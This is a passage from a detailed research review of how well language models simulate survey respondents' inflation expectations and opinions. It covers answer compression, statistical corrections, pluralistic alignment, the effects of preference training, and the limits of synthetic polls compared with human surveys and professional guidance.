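| 1 | 2.0% | 7.2% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 14.4% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 20.0% | 22.8% | 20.3% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 16.1% | 21.8% |
| Average | 3.68 | 3.43 | 3.68 |
| Standard deviation | 0.84 | 1.13 | 1.06 |

Abels and colleagues tested the method on World Values Survey questions in ten populations, from Sweden to Ghana, with 12 models that included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their personas described real respondents' values, such as their views on religion and authority, instead of their demographics. These personas made the average answers more accurate, especially for countries that models usually represent poorly, but the answers still varied too little. The researchers then corrected the spread on each question by using the temperature that worked best on the other questions, which brought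 the distributions much closer to the human ones.

The correction doesn't change any persona's average, so the gaps between groups stay the same. This is useful if the gaps are right, but it preserves any errors in them. The correction targets overall disagreement and uses one temperature for everyone, so the groups that disagree most in reality may not be the ones that disagree most in the simulation.

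The method spreads out each persona's probabilities without moving the personas' averages apart. If it were applied to density forecasts of inflation, it could therefore make every simulated person less certain without making them disagree more.

### Correcting estimates with a small human sample

Researchers can also interview a few people, measure the model's error on them and use it to correct the simulated average. Krsteski and colleagues tested the formula

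θ = (1/N) Σ_i λŷ_i + (1/n) Σ_j (y_j − λŷ_j).

The first sum covers *N* people for whom the researchers have only a profile and a synthetic answer *ŷ*. The second covers *n* people who have also given a real answer *y*. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the model.

Suppose the average inflation forecast from synthetic respondents is 3.0%. A separate sample of 100 people expects 4.6% on average, and the model predicts an average of 3.1% for the same people. With λ at 1, the corrected estimate is 3.0 + (4.6 − 3.1) = 4.5%. With λ at 0.3, it is 0.3 × 3.0 + (4.6 − 0.3 × 3.1) = 4.57%. With λ at 0, it is the human average, 4.6%.

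Krsteski and colleagues applied this method to the questions about living standards, the Supreme Court and calorie intake, using 100 human answers for each. Four ways of generating synthetic answers had average errors of 35% to 86% without correction. When the researchers chose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, the errors fell to between 3% and 5%.

Most of this improvement came from the human sample. λ averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so the estimates relied mainly on people's answers. Precision is a better measure of the model's contribution. Across the three questions, adding synthetic answers improved precision as much as an average of 2 to 7 extra interviews per 100 would have, depending on how the researchers generated the answers. The largest gain was 14, for calorie intake. Fixing λ at 1 made the estimates less precise than those from the human sample alone.

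The gain depends on how well the synthetic answers predict real ones. If the number of synthetic respondents is very large, the gain in effective sample size is at most

ρ² / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between synthetic and real answers. A model that predicted inflation forecasts from demographics as well as Rillo's regression, with an R² of 4.1%, could therefore add at most about 4 interviews' worth of information per 100. At the 37.5% that the finance chiefs' simulation reached with their earlier answers, the gain could rise to 60 per 100.

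A sample of 100 people would also be too small for most work on inflation expectations. If their answers have a standard deviation of 11 points, the average has a standard error of 1.1 points, which is larger than the gap between income groups in some data. Increasing the effective sample size by 4% would reduce the standard error only to about 1.08 points.

Correcting the overall average can make estimates for some groups less accurate. In the calorie data, the correction reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. Researchers need enough human answers from both groups to correct a gap between them reliably.

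The formula can also correct other averages, such as the share of people who expect deflation or the average width of people's density forecasts, so it could help with all five population measures if each group has enough people. But it corrects only the estimate, not the synthetic answers, so a researcher who uses those answers for another purpose still has the original errors.

Researchers who train the model on some human answers should still keep most of the answers for correction. When Krsteski and colleagues split 1,000 calorie responses between the two uses, the error was smallest with 20% for training and 80% for correction.

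### Whether larger models will help

Larger base models are better at simulating opinions, but the gains differ between populations. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, first tested 85 small models with the same design and training text but different amounts of computing power. They fitted the relationship

log L = α + β log C,

where *L* is the model's error and *C* is the computing power used to train it. If β is −0.1, for example, ten times as much computing power reduces the error by about 21%. On World Values Survey questions, computing power explained 85% of the variation in error.

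They then tested 35 existing base models with up to 70 billion parameters. General ability explained 60% of the variation in how accurately the models simulated Canadians but only 6% for Pakistanis. The link was stronger for places whose cities the training text mentioned more often. Improving models' general ability may therefore help least with populations that are rarely written about in English.

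Ziems and colleagues estimate that about 83 times as much computing power could bring the error for Myanmar close to zero. This estimate is doubtful because it extends a trend far beyond the small models used to fit it. Under the equation above, the error keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

Progress was slower when the models had to predict how people would change. In a survey that followed Americans from 1986 to 2019, the models predicted each person's last answers from their earlier ones. The best model was right 65% of the time, and the researchers estimate that gaining another 5 percentage points would take more than 1,000 times as much computing power. This task is closer to tracking expectations than predicting answers to a single survey is, although the last two rounds were eight years apart.

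The study covers only base models, while most simulations use assistants. Jang and colleagues found that assistant training made it harder for models to produce varied answers, so a larger base model may not lead to a more realistic simulated population. Answers from the six recent models in Powdthavee's study still varied too little. Size may help more with describing opinion distributions, which Grief-Albert and colleagues found larger models generally did more accurately.

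### Why expectations are harder than attitudes

None of these studies used household inflation forecasts to test description, the two distribution corrections or correction with human data. Expectations are harder to reproduce because they can change quickly with the news. A model that accurately described households' expectations in early 2021 would have missed the later surge in deflation expectations.

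A model can't account for news that is in neither its training data nor its prompt. Listing recent price rises in the prompt, as Anesti and colleagues did, helps the model estimate the new average expectation, but doesn't show which households noticed the rises or how they interpreted them.

Training on past distributions has the same limitation. Kambhatla and colleagues warn that their correction may need refitting as opinions change. A temperature chosen in a calm year could be too low when households start to disagree more, and the method that preserves the average would preserve an outdated average. To test these remedies, researchers should fit them on one period and evaluate them on later months in which inflation changed sharply. Most of these studies instead left out random questions from the same survey, which doesn't test whether a method can follow such changes.

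Even testing on old surveys can be misleading. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested models trained on text from as late as 2024 or 2025 against opinions from 2019, and noted that the models may blend opinions from different years. A model asked for the 2019 distribution of inflation expectations might draw partly on what people wrote after prices surged.

Of these remedies, only correction with new human answers measures the change directly, and it requires interviewing people after the news. The best value of λ may also change, because the estimate has to rely more on the human sample if a price shock weakens the relationship between synthetic and real answers.

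## What the failures mean for pluralistic alignment

Developers align a language model by training it to act on people's intentions and values. Because people's values differ, a model that fits the average person may serve many others badly. Pluralistic alignment is the aim of building models that can represent diverse values and perspectives. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three forms of it:

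- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public finds acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model reflects a particular viewpoint or group when told to.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

### What each form would require for inflation

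If someone asks a model what inflation will be over the next 12 months, an Overton-pluralistic reply would give several forecasts with reasons, such as 2% if energy prices fall and 5% if wages rise quickly. Compression matters least here because the model only has to describe the range, which it can do in a single reply. Several models described a group's answers better than they simulated its members.

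The harder problem is deciding which forecasts are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a large part of the population would agree with it. These criteria can conflict. In August 2022, about 26% of SCE respondents expected deflation three years ahead, a view that may have wide support but little evidence. Including it might create a false balance, but omitting it would leave out what about a quarter of respondents expected. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has.

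A steerable model should forecast higher inflation when answering as someone with a low income than as someone with a high one. Missing or reversed gaps between groups, such as the nearly absent age gap in GPT-3.5's answers, are therefore failures of steerability. But even a model with the right gaps couldn't represent an income group with one number, because the group's members disagree.

Compression harms distributional pluralism most, because a model that gives nearly the same forecast every time can't match the spread of households' answers.

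Whether a model succeeds also depends on which population it is judged against. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how a model should respond to disagreement from whose judgments define success. A model could match American households as a whole and still misrepresent every income group. If researchers test each group separately, the model must also reproduce the differences in spread between groups.

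All three forms of pluralism concern differences between people, so each person's own uncertainty is easy to miss. If the question asks for a density forecast, distributional pluralism requires the right mix of confident and unsure respondents, not just one averaged density.

### When part of the disagreement is error

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish reasonable answers from correct ones. They count an answer as correct if people can conclusively verify it or almost everyone accepts it. A question about inflation over the next year has only reasonable answers when someone asks it, but it has a correct answer once the year is over. Moral questions rarely change in this way.

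Once the outcome is known, people's errors have two parts:

average squared error = (average forecast − outcome)² + variance of the forecasts.

In the earlier two-group example, the average forecast was 4% and the variance was 17. If inflation is 3%, the households' average squared error is 1 + 17 = 18. A model that answered like a randomly chosen household would have the same expected error, while one that always gave the household average would have a squared error of 1. The same reply therefore can't both reproduce people's disagreement and give everyone an accurate forecast. Not all of this error comes from mistakes in reasoning, since an unexpected oil shock can make a sensible forecast wrong.

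The case for giving everyone the best available forecast is strong. People with lower incomes tend to be too pessimistic about the economy, so a model that gave poorer users gloomier forecasts to match their group's expectations would reinforce an error that may already be costing them money.

A central bank, by contrast, needs to know what households believe, including their mistakes, to predict how they will behave. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) argues similarly that a simulation is useful for social research only if it also reflects people's misinformed and prejudiced views. In the Bank of England study, some of GPT-3.5's gaps in perceived inflation between demographic groups were closer to official statistics than the gaps between real respondents were. That is a fault when the model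 is simulating respondents, even though it would be a strength if the model were giving advice.

*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) uses political theory to describe a related choice between acting as a delegate, who mirrors the preferences people express, and acting as a trustee, who judges what serves their interests. The case for a trustee is stronger for forecasts than for values, because someone who asks about inflation usually wants to know what will happen rather than hear their own guess repeated.

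The two needs conflict only if one answer has to meet both. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how closely a model resembles people separately from how much people like its replies. Applied to inflation, this would separate forecasting from representing what people expect. A model asked what inflation will be would give its best forecast and the uncertainty around it, which developers could check against the outcome. If asked what households expect, it would give a distribution of their expectations, which developers could check against a survey.

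Separating the tasks also avoids making every assistant more human-like, which Yuan and colleagues warn could help with impersonation and manipulation. But the tasks can be hard to tell apart. A user who mentions being 45 and earning $40,000 before asking about inflation has given the same facts as a persona prompt, but wants advice. Those facts should affect the answer when the model is simulating a respondent, but not when it is forecasting national inflation for the user. Developers could test whether a model makes this distinction by putting the same profile in both kinds of prompt.

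### Whether training on human preferences narrows answers

Developers commonly train a model to produce the kinds of replies that people prefer when comparing its outputs. This could make the model less representative of people's own expectations, because people may prefer a careful forecast of 3% from an assistant even if they would answer 8% themselves.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, compared nine models with Americans' answers to 1,498 Pew survey questions. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had been through this kind of training, typically put more than 99% of the probability on one answer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the base model davinci scored 0.80 for people earning under $30,000 and 0.78 for those earning $100,000 or more. Text-davinci-003 matched both groups less well, scoring 0.69 and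 0.71, and was slightly closer to the higher earners. Telling models which group to represent helped only modestly.

These models are now old, and the comparison doesn't isolate preference training, because OpenAI hadn't published full details of how it made them. AI21 Labs' feedback-trained model behaved much like the company's base models. But Sorensen and colleagues found a pattern similar to OpenAI's when they compared base and aligned versions of several other models. For Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 in the base version to 0.53 in the aligned version, on a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical.

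Lyman and colleagues compared base and aligned versions of six open models. In one experiment, the models received the profiles of 1,322 Americans and listed four words to describe supporters of each main party. The aligned models' words were more positive and less extreme than the base models'. Alignment brought the models' answers closer to people's in some respects, such as how often they mentioned social groups, but moved them further away in how extreme they were.

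In another experiment, the prompt stated the persona's attitude to a group, and a third of the prompts specified dislike. About a third of the base models' replies were negative, but only about 9% of the aligned models' were. However, the base models often failed to stop after four words. Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither type is always better for simulation. If aligned models also avoid negative answers about the economy, alignment could remove some of the pessimistic forecasts that are common among households, but the experiments didn't test this.

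Yuan and colleagues explain why preference training can move a model away from human answers even when people wrote all the training text. In its standard form, the training aims for

new share of answer y = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Σ_k p(k) exp(r(k)/β),

where *p* is the original share, *r* measures how much people prefer the answer, and a smaller β makes preferences count for more. Suppose 50% of people forecast inflation of 3%, 30% forecast 5% and 20% forecast 10%, and that *r*/β is 1, 0 and −1 for these answers. The shares become 78%, 17% and 4%, and the standard deviation falls from 2.6 points to 1.5.

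If people preferred the highest forecast instead, with the values of *r*/β reversed, the shares would be 18%, 29% and 53%, and the standard deviation would rise to 3.0. Preference training therefore doesn't always narrow the answers. But if a model starts with the human distribution, any preference for some answers over others moves it away from that distribution. Training could correct a model that starts with the wrong distribution, but only if people's preferences happened to offset its errors. Yuan and colleagues found no consistent evidence of this in three preference datasets.

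They also tested the theory by training two small models on answers that people had written and voted on. Giving more weight to the popular answers made the models worse at predicting new human answers than weighting all answers equally. Favouring the unpopular answers also made them worse. Assigning the same weights at random hurt predictions at least as much, so the problem was the unequal weighting itself rather than which answers it favoured.

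*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, uses psychology experiments instead of opinion surveys. It measured how well models predicted the responses of 208,021 participants. Training a base model to follow instructions made its predictions worse by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. This effect is small, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. The trained models were also less accurate at picking people's most likely response, so overconfidence can't be the only cause. Adding facts about each participant, such as age and education, hardly changed the predictions.

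Binz and colleagues also found losses in models trained for reasoning or for processing images, so preference training isn't the only kind that has this effect. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) argues that aligned models are better at predicting what people should do than what they actually do. If so, a model asked about inflation would give a sensible forecast instead of a typical household's.

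Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, disagree that alignment removes useful diversity. They compared the base and chat versions of a small Llama 2 model on 434 controversial questions. The base model usually answered either yes or no, in replies that averaged 37 words. The chat model's replies averaged 412 words and more often presented both sides. Most of what the chat model left out was unhelpful, so they conclude that alignment mainly moves diversity from separate replies into a single reply.

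That is good for someone who asks for advice, but it doesn't help a survey simulation, because a synthetic respondent that must give one number can't present both sides. The finding also covers only open-ended questions and an old model. *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) reached a less favourable conclusion about aligned models.

The evidence suggests that assistant training often makes models' answers less representative, and that preference training contributes to this. Assistant training probably doesn't fully explain compression, because base models also simulate people inaccurately. None of the inflation studies appears to have compared a base model with its own aligned version, so the size of the effect on expectations is unknown.

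The damage isn't inevitable either. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses feedback to train a small model to present several perspectives. Yuan and colleagues restored both typical human answers and the variation around them most reliably by training directly on people's responses. But one of the models that Jo trained on distributions lost some of its creative ability, which is another reason to keep a model that represents people separate from a general assistant.

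### Adding perspectives within each group

Simulations can also try to restore variety without retraining the model. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, proposed a way to do this in September 2026. Their method estimates a country's answers to a question in three steps:

1. **Build the groups.** The method always uses age and gender, and a language model decides whether education, religion and ethnicity are also relevant. Public statistics give the size of each group. If 16% of adults are women aged 30 to 44 and 40% of adults have a degree, the method estimates that 6.4% are both. This assumes that the traits are unrelated, so the model then removes combinations it considers implausible.
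2. **Write several perspectives for each group.** These represent people who have the same traits but see the question differently.
3. **Predict and average the answers.** The model predicts a distribution for each perspective. The method averages these within each group, then across groups.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 28,763 combinations of country and question, using four small or medium-sized open models. The predicted distributions were 8.4% to 26.4% closer to people's answers than those from Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on text from different communities.

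On the main set of questions, using only one perspective per group did more harm than any other simplification tested. In a separate check against survey records for individual groups, using several perspectives reduced the average distance from 0.38 to 0.27. This suggests that the improvement didn't come only from errors in different groups cancelling out. But it doesn't show that the gaps between groups were right, because spreading out every group's answers could reduce the distance even if the answers were identical across groups.

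Giving every group equal weight also worked better than weighting groups by size, which is strange for a method meant to represent a population. Wu and colleagues found that predictions were less accurate for larger groups, so equal weights may have helped by reducing the influence of those errors.

The questions covered social values and health, not economic expectations. Inflation would be a harder test, partly because the method's list of traits doesn't include income. The method could generate the perspectives of someone worried about food prices and someone who expects a recession, variation that a demographic profile leaves out. But it weights all perspectives in a group equally, whether they represent half the group or almost no one, so the model could produce plausible reasons for disagreement and still misjudge how much people disagree.

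### Whether steering by group stereotypes people

Critics object that a model told to answer as a member of a group may produce a stereotype. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can hide differences in views among the people in them, and Kambhatla and colleagues warn that evaluating models by demographic group risks treating people as if their group defined them. The evidence on European attitudes supports this concern, since profiles explained far more of the variance in two models' answers than in people's.

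The objection is especially strong for inflation, because a person's demographic group is a weak predictor of what that person expects. A model that inferred people's expectations from their group would be wrong about many of them, and could treat them unfairly if it adjusted its advice to match.

A model that represents "the public" without distinguishing groups can match the majority while misrepresenting everyone else, and good average results can hide this. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, point out that alignment decisions often overlook social diversity. Santurkar and colleagues could show that models represented people over 65 and widowed people poorly only because they compared results by group. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found that training on a small survey sample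 balanced several kinds of accuracy well, but that accuracy could vary between parts of the sample.

Both concerns are valid, but they apply to different uses of demographic information. Checking a model's errors by group doesn't require the model to treat any user as typical of a group. Asking for the whole distribution of a group's answers may also cause less stereotyping than asking for one representative answer, as Kambhatla and colleagues suggest, because a distribution can show that the group's members disagree.

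Steering a conversation by demographics is harder to justify, unless the user has asked what a group thinks. Even then, the method can leave out some of the minorities it is supposed to represent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their plausibility check may remove real but uncommon combinations of traits. Demographic categories also miss minorities of opinion. For example, the SCE respondents who expected deflation in 2022 might have been spread across many groups without being a majority in any of them.

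### What an expectations test adds

Most tests of pluralistic alignment use questions about values, which have no outcome to check. If a model's answers differ from people's, researchers can measure the difference but can't tell whether the model has replaced people's views with more accurate ones. With inflation, they can compare the answers the model gives for households with the households' actual answers, the model's own forecast and the eventual inflation rate.

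This makes it possible to test whether a model confuses what it predicts with what people believe. One simple measure would be

s = (H − R) / (H − F),

where *H* is the average household forecast, *R* is the average in the model's simulation of households, and *F* is the model's own best forecast. If households expect 5%, the model forecasts 3% and its simulated households expect 3.5%, *s* is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A value of 0 means that the simulation matches the household average, and a value of 1 means that it merely repeats the model's forecast. The measure works only when *H* and *F* are well apart, and it doesn't show whether the simulated households disagree enough.

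Researchers could measure *s* separately for each income or education group. If *s* were higher for groups whose forecasts are less accurate, the model would be replacing more of those groups' beliefs with its own than it does for other groups. A test on values couldn't reveal this, because values have no independent standard of accuracy.

Expectations surveys can also collect density forecasts, which researchers can use to test whether a model represents how unsure each person is. They can't test this with a survey that records only whether someone supports a policy. With monthly surveys, they can also test whether a model's estimates of people's views change when those views do.

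Passing an expectations test wouldn't show that a model represents moral or political views well. Preference training may affect those views more, since people feel more strongly about which answers are acceptable. An expectations test checks whether a model can report a belief accurately even when there is good reason to predict something else, and it is most useful alongside tests on values.

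## What the failures mean for using models in place of opinion polls

Polling people has become harder. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) reports that the response rate of American telephone surveys fell from over 35% in the 1990s to 6% in 2018. Some companies now sell survey results that come entirely from synthetic respondents. Whether these are good enough depends on which figure the buyer needs, because compression makes some figures unusable but barely affects others.

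### Averages, tails and sudden changes

Suppose people's inflation forecasts follow a bell curve with a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 4 points. Then 15.9% of people expect inflation above 7%. In a simulation with the same mean but a standard deviation of 1 point, the share is 0.003%. A sample of 10,000 respondents would include about 1,590 such people in the first case and most likely none in the second.

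| Share of respondents expecting | SD of 4 points | SD of 2 points | SD of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation above 3% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Inflation above 5% | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Inflation above 7% | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| Deflation | 22.7% | 6.7% | 0.1% |

The share above the mean is right in every column, but the error grows quickly further from the mean. Even a model with half the human standard deviation, which is better than most of the inflation studies found, understates the share above 7% by a factor of seven.

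Compression can also exaggerate a change in the share of people above a threshold. If the mean in this example rises from 3% to 6%, the share expecting more than 5% rises from 31% to 60%. In the simulation with a standard deviation of 1 point, it rises from 2% to 84%. A newspaper that reported the simulated share would first understate and then overstate how many households were worried.

Multiplying each synthetic answer's distance from the mean by four would fix this example, but only because we know the true standard deviation and the shape of the distribution. Real forecasts don't follow a neat bell curve, and we would have to survey people to measure the spread of their forecasts.

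### Why thousands of answers can hold little information

A poll's margin of error measures how far its average might be from the population's because of chance in who took part. The usual formula gives a margin of only 0.02 points for 10,000 synthetic answers with a standard deviation of 1 point. But this margin measures how much the average would change if someone ran the same model again, not how close the model's average is to the public's.

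All the synthetic answers share the model's own error, so adding more of them doesn't remove it. If the model's average is wrong by *b*, and *n* answers have a standard deviation of *s*, then

expected squared error = b² + s²/n.

Only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. If *b* is 0.5 points, the typical error stays at about 0.5 points, 25 times the stated margin. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 4 points, a random sample of 64 people would be equally accurate. If people disagree more, with a standard deviation of 11 points as in the SCE, matching the model's accuracy would take 484 interviews. These comparisons assume a value for *b*, which nobody can know without asking people.

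A regression run on synthetic answers estimates how the model turns a profile into an answer, and its small standard errors mostly reflect how consistently the model does so. Asking the model to answer 30 times for each profile and treating the replies as coming from 30 different people would cut the standard errors by a factor of about 5.5 without adding any information about the public.

In an early study, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) showed how far such regressions can mislead. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo the profiles of 7,530 participants in the American National Election Study, including their party and ideology. The model rated social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). For each of the 11 groups that the human survey also covered, the model's average rating was within one standard deviation of people's average.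 This is a loose standard, since one standard deviation is around 20 points, but the model also put the groups in largely the right order.

The synthetic data were much worse at reproducing the relationships between profiles and ratings. When Bisbee and colleagues regressed the ratings on the profiles, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the human data, and 32% of these had the opposite sign (about 15% of all coefficients). Some reversals may be harmless, since a coefficient near zero can change sign without changing the conclusion. But a researcher with only the synthetic data couldn't have known which results to trust.

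Compression also makes real surveys seem to need fewer people than they do. Bisbee and colleagues examined how much more warmly partisans rate their own party than the other, and calculated how many people a survey would need for an 80% chance of detecting a change in that gap since 2012. The result was 129 people using the human data but only 16 using the synthetic data, because the model exaggerated the change and halved the spread. A survey of 16 real people would have had only about a 15% chance of detecting the change found in the human data.

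### Newer models and real polls

ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo is long outdated. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on a panel of Dutch households. They built personas from people's background facts and pre-2023 survey answers, then had the models predict the same people's later answers to multiple-choice questions. The table shows GPT-5.4's results for 500 people on the panel's regular questions, which cover subjects such as health, work and politics. A distance of zero means the model's answers have the same distribution as people's.

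| Information about the person | Answers predicted exactly | Distance from people's distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.53 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.38 |
| Background facts and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 0.34 |
| The same, plus the earlier answers closest in meaning | 53.1% | 0.31 |

The model got almost half the answers right without any information about the person, and all the information it was then given added only about 5 percentage points. No model could reach 100%, because people don't always give the same answer when asked again. The predicted distributions of answers improved much more, so the personas were more useful for describing the public than for predicting individuals.

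The personas also failed to reproduce the groups found among real respondents. Jia and colleagues sorted the real respondents into clusters with similar answers, then did the same with the personas. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between the two sets of clusters and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and persona scored about 0.01 or less, and the best scored 0.13. If a company used such answers to divide its customers into types, most of those types would not exist among its real customers.

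How much people disagreed on a question was the best predictor of whether a persona would answer it correctly. Personas did best on questions with few options where most people gave the same answer, which are also the questions where a poll is least informative. They did worst on questions with varied answers and for people whose answers were unusual. Jia and colleagues didn't test questions like the SCE's, where respondents can type in any number.

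Asking a model directly for the public's answers doesn't require it to simulate individuals, so compression can't explain its errors. But the average it gives can still be badly wrong. Parikh and colleagues examined daily predictions from the 2024 American presidential campaign, in which models estimated the percentage of voters who would view each candidate favourably. All nine versions with usable answers overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability. Their median was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave figures well above 80%.

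For Donald Trump, the errors were usually 5 to 10 points, and their direction depended on the poll used for comparison. Internet access didn't reliably improve the predictions. The comparison is inexact because the models were predicting an exit poll of voters, while three of the five benchmark polls covered all adults. This mismatch could explain a few points of error, but hardly 30. The models are also from 2024, and a simple request may not produce their best predictions.

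Synthetic polls have also performed poorly in more recent tests. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports that digital twins, which are synthetic versions of particular people, estimated public opinion poorly in a Pew Research Center experiment, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Smith's companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the synthetic respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal. Jia and colleagues found no large differences in accuracy by sex, age or household type, but they didn't compare parties or ethnic groups.

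Elections let researchers check predictions against votes instead of another survey. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares predictions for 14 races. For the margin between the two main parties, the synthetic data had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this result, and 14 races are too few to measure the difference precisely. The polls' error also shows that human surveys are an imperfect standard.

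Synthetic polls may still do well on a few familiar subjects. For *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight built the best synthetic poll it could. The poll recovered the overall pattern of partisan opinion on some prominent political questions but failed on almost everything else, including breakdowns by group.

### Why experiments are easier to predict

Defenders of synthetic respondents can cite a better result from a 2026 *Nature* study led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar. The study used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments involving almost 120,000 Americans. According to a commentary by Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, the researchers gave the model profiles of hypothetical participants with the messages and questions from each experiment, then compared its answers across conditions.

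The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. An earlier version of the study, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The correlation remained high for experiments whose results were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have been repeating published findings.

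This success is compatible with severe compression, because the effect of a message on the average person is

average effect = average answer with the message − average answer without it.

Suppose a message about monetary policy lowers people's average inflation forecast from 5.0% to 4.2%, and individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A model gives 3.5% for every persona without the message and 2.7% for every persona with it. The model's forecasts have no spread within either group, and both averages are 1.5 points too low. But because the error is the same in both averages, it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and the model correctly predicts that the message lowers the average forecast by 0.8 points.

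A model's predictions can correlate highly with real effects even when the predicted sizes are wrong. If three messages have real effects of 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1. GPT-4 made this kind of error, estimating effects at about twice their real size. Its estimates are good enough for choosing which of several messages to test, but not for deciding how many people to recruit. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a researcher who relied on an estimate twice the true size would recruit only a quarter of the people needed.

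An average effect can also hide opposite reactions. If a message lowers forecasts by 2 points for half the population and raises them by 2 points for the other half, the average effect is zero. A model that predicts no reaction from anyone would match this average but be wrong about every person. So researchers who want to know whom a message affects still need a model that produces realistic differences between people.

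Bickley also points out that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. This supports using models to choose between ideas before an experiment with people, but not using them to replace a poll, which has to get the level of opinion right as well as the difference between two conditions.

### Groups that disappear from the results

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argue that language models shouldn't replace human participants because they can misportray and flatten identity groups. Misportraying a group means giving it the wrong views, perhaps because much of the training text about the group came from outsiders. Flattening a group means understating the differences among its members, as when every simulated member mildly supports a policy that bitterly divides the real group.

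Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, cite this work as evidence that synthetic respondents vary too little. They also warn that models are particularly limited on marginalised groups, culturally specific ideas and emotionally charged subjects, because developers train them to avoid controversial positions.

The failures weaken the financial case for synthetic polls. Such polls save the most money on people who are expensive to reach, but Rothschild and colleagues suspect that synthetic answers are usually least accurate for the same people. Someone who is hard to interview may also have left little writing for a model to learn from.

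Accurate national figures can hide large errors for small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the population and the model misstates its support for a policy by 20 percentage points, the national figure changes by only 1 point. Most users wouldn't notice, although the model's estimate for the group would be useless.

### What professional guidance requires

Rothschild and colleagues wrote their report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters. AAPOR's executive council commissioned and accepted it in May 2026, though the recommendations are the task force's own. Under its disclosure rules, a survey that uses AI must state at least:

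- which tasks the AI performed;
- how many human respondents took part;
- how the researchers validated the results and what human oversight there was.

A second set of disclosures applies to studies that others need to reproduce or audit. The second item in the list above is the most revealing one for a poll with no human participants, because the number reported would be zero.

The task force considers synthetic respondents the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys. It sees serious risks in using them beyond clearly labelled pretests, pilot work and exploratory checks. It avoids the common term "synthetic samples" because nobody has drawn a sample from a population. Researchers should assess whether the model performs the intended task, how well it does so, and whether its answers stay consistent when the prompt or model changes and when the same task is repeated. They shouldn't assume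 that success at one task carries over to another or that past performance will continue. They also shouldn't rely only on other language models to judge the results.

In *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, Deane (2026) says that Pew doesn't use AI to create or model synthetic public opinion. Pew has tested the method, but only to learn about it, not to report the results as opinion.

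### Checks for each use

**Testing a questionnaire** is the safest use, because a single persona that reaches the wrong question is enough to reveal a fault. Compression can still hide faults on rare routes through the survey. If people who expect deflation receive an extra question, there is about an even chance, in the example with a standard deviation of 1 point, that none of 500 personas would receive it. Testers should set some answers themselves so that every route is tested. They should also try the wording on real people, since a model may give sensible answers to a question about percentages that confuses many respondents.

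Estimating an average with a model requires a comparison with people who answered the same question, in the same format and at about the same time. Users should judge the estimate by the size of the model's past errors, not by a margin of error calculated from the number of personas. If forecasts have a standard deviation of 4 points, measuring the model's error to within 0.4 points takes nearly 400 interviews. For inflation, those interviews would estimate the average almost as precisely without the model. A synthetic poll therefore saves much money only if the same check remains valid for other questions or later months, and the user has to test whether it does. Otherwise, it is safer to correct each estimate with new human answers.

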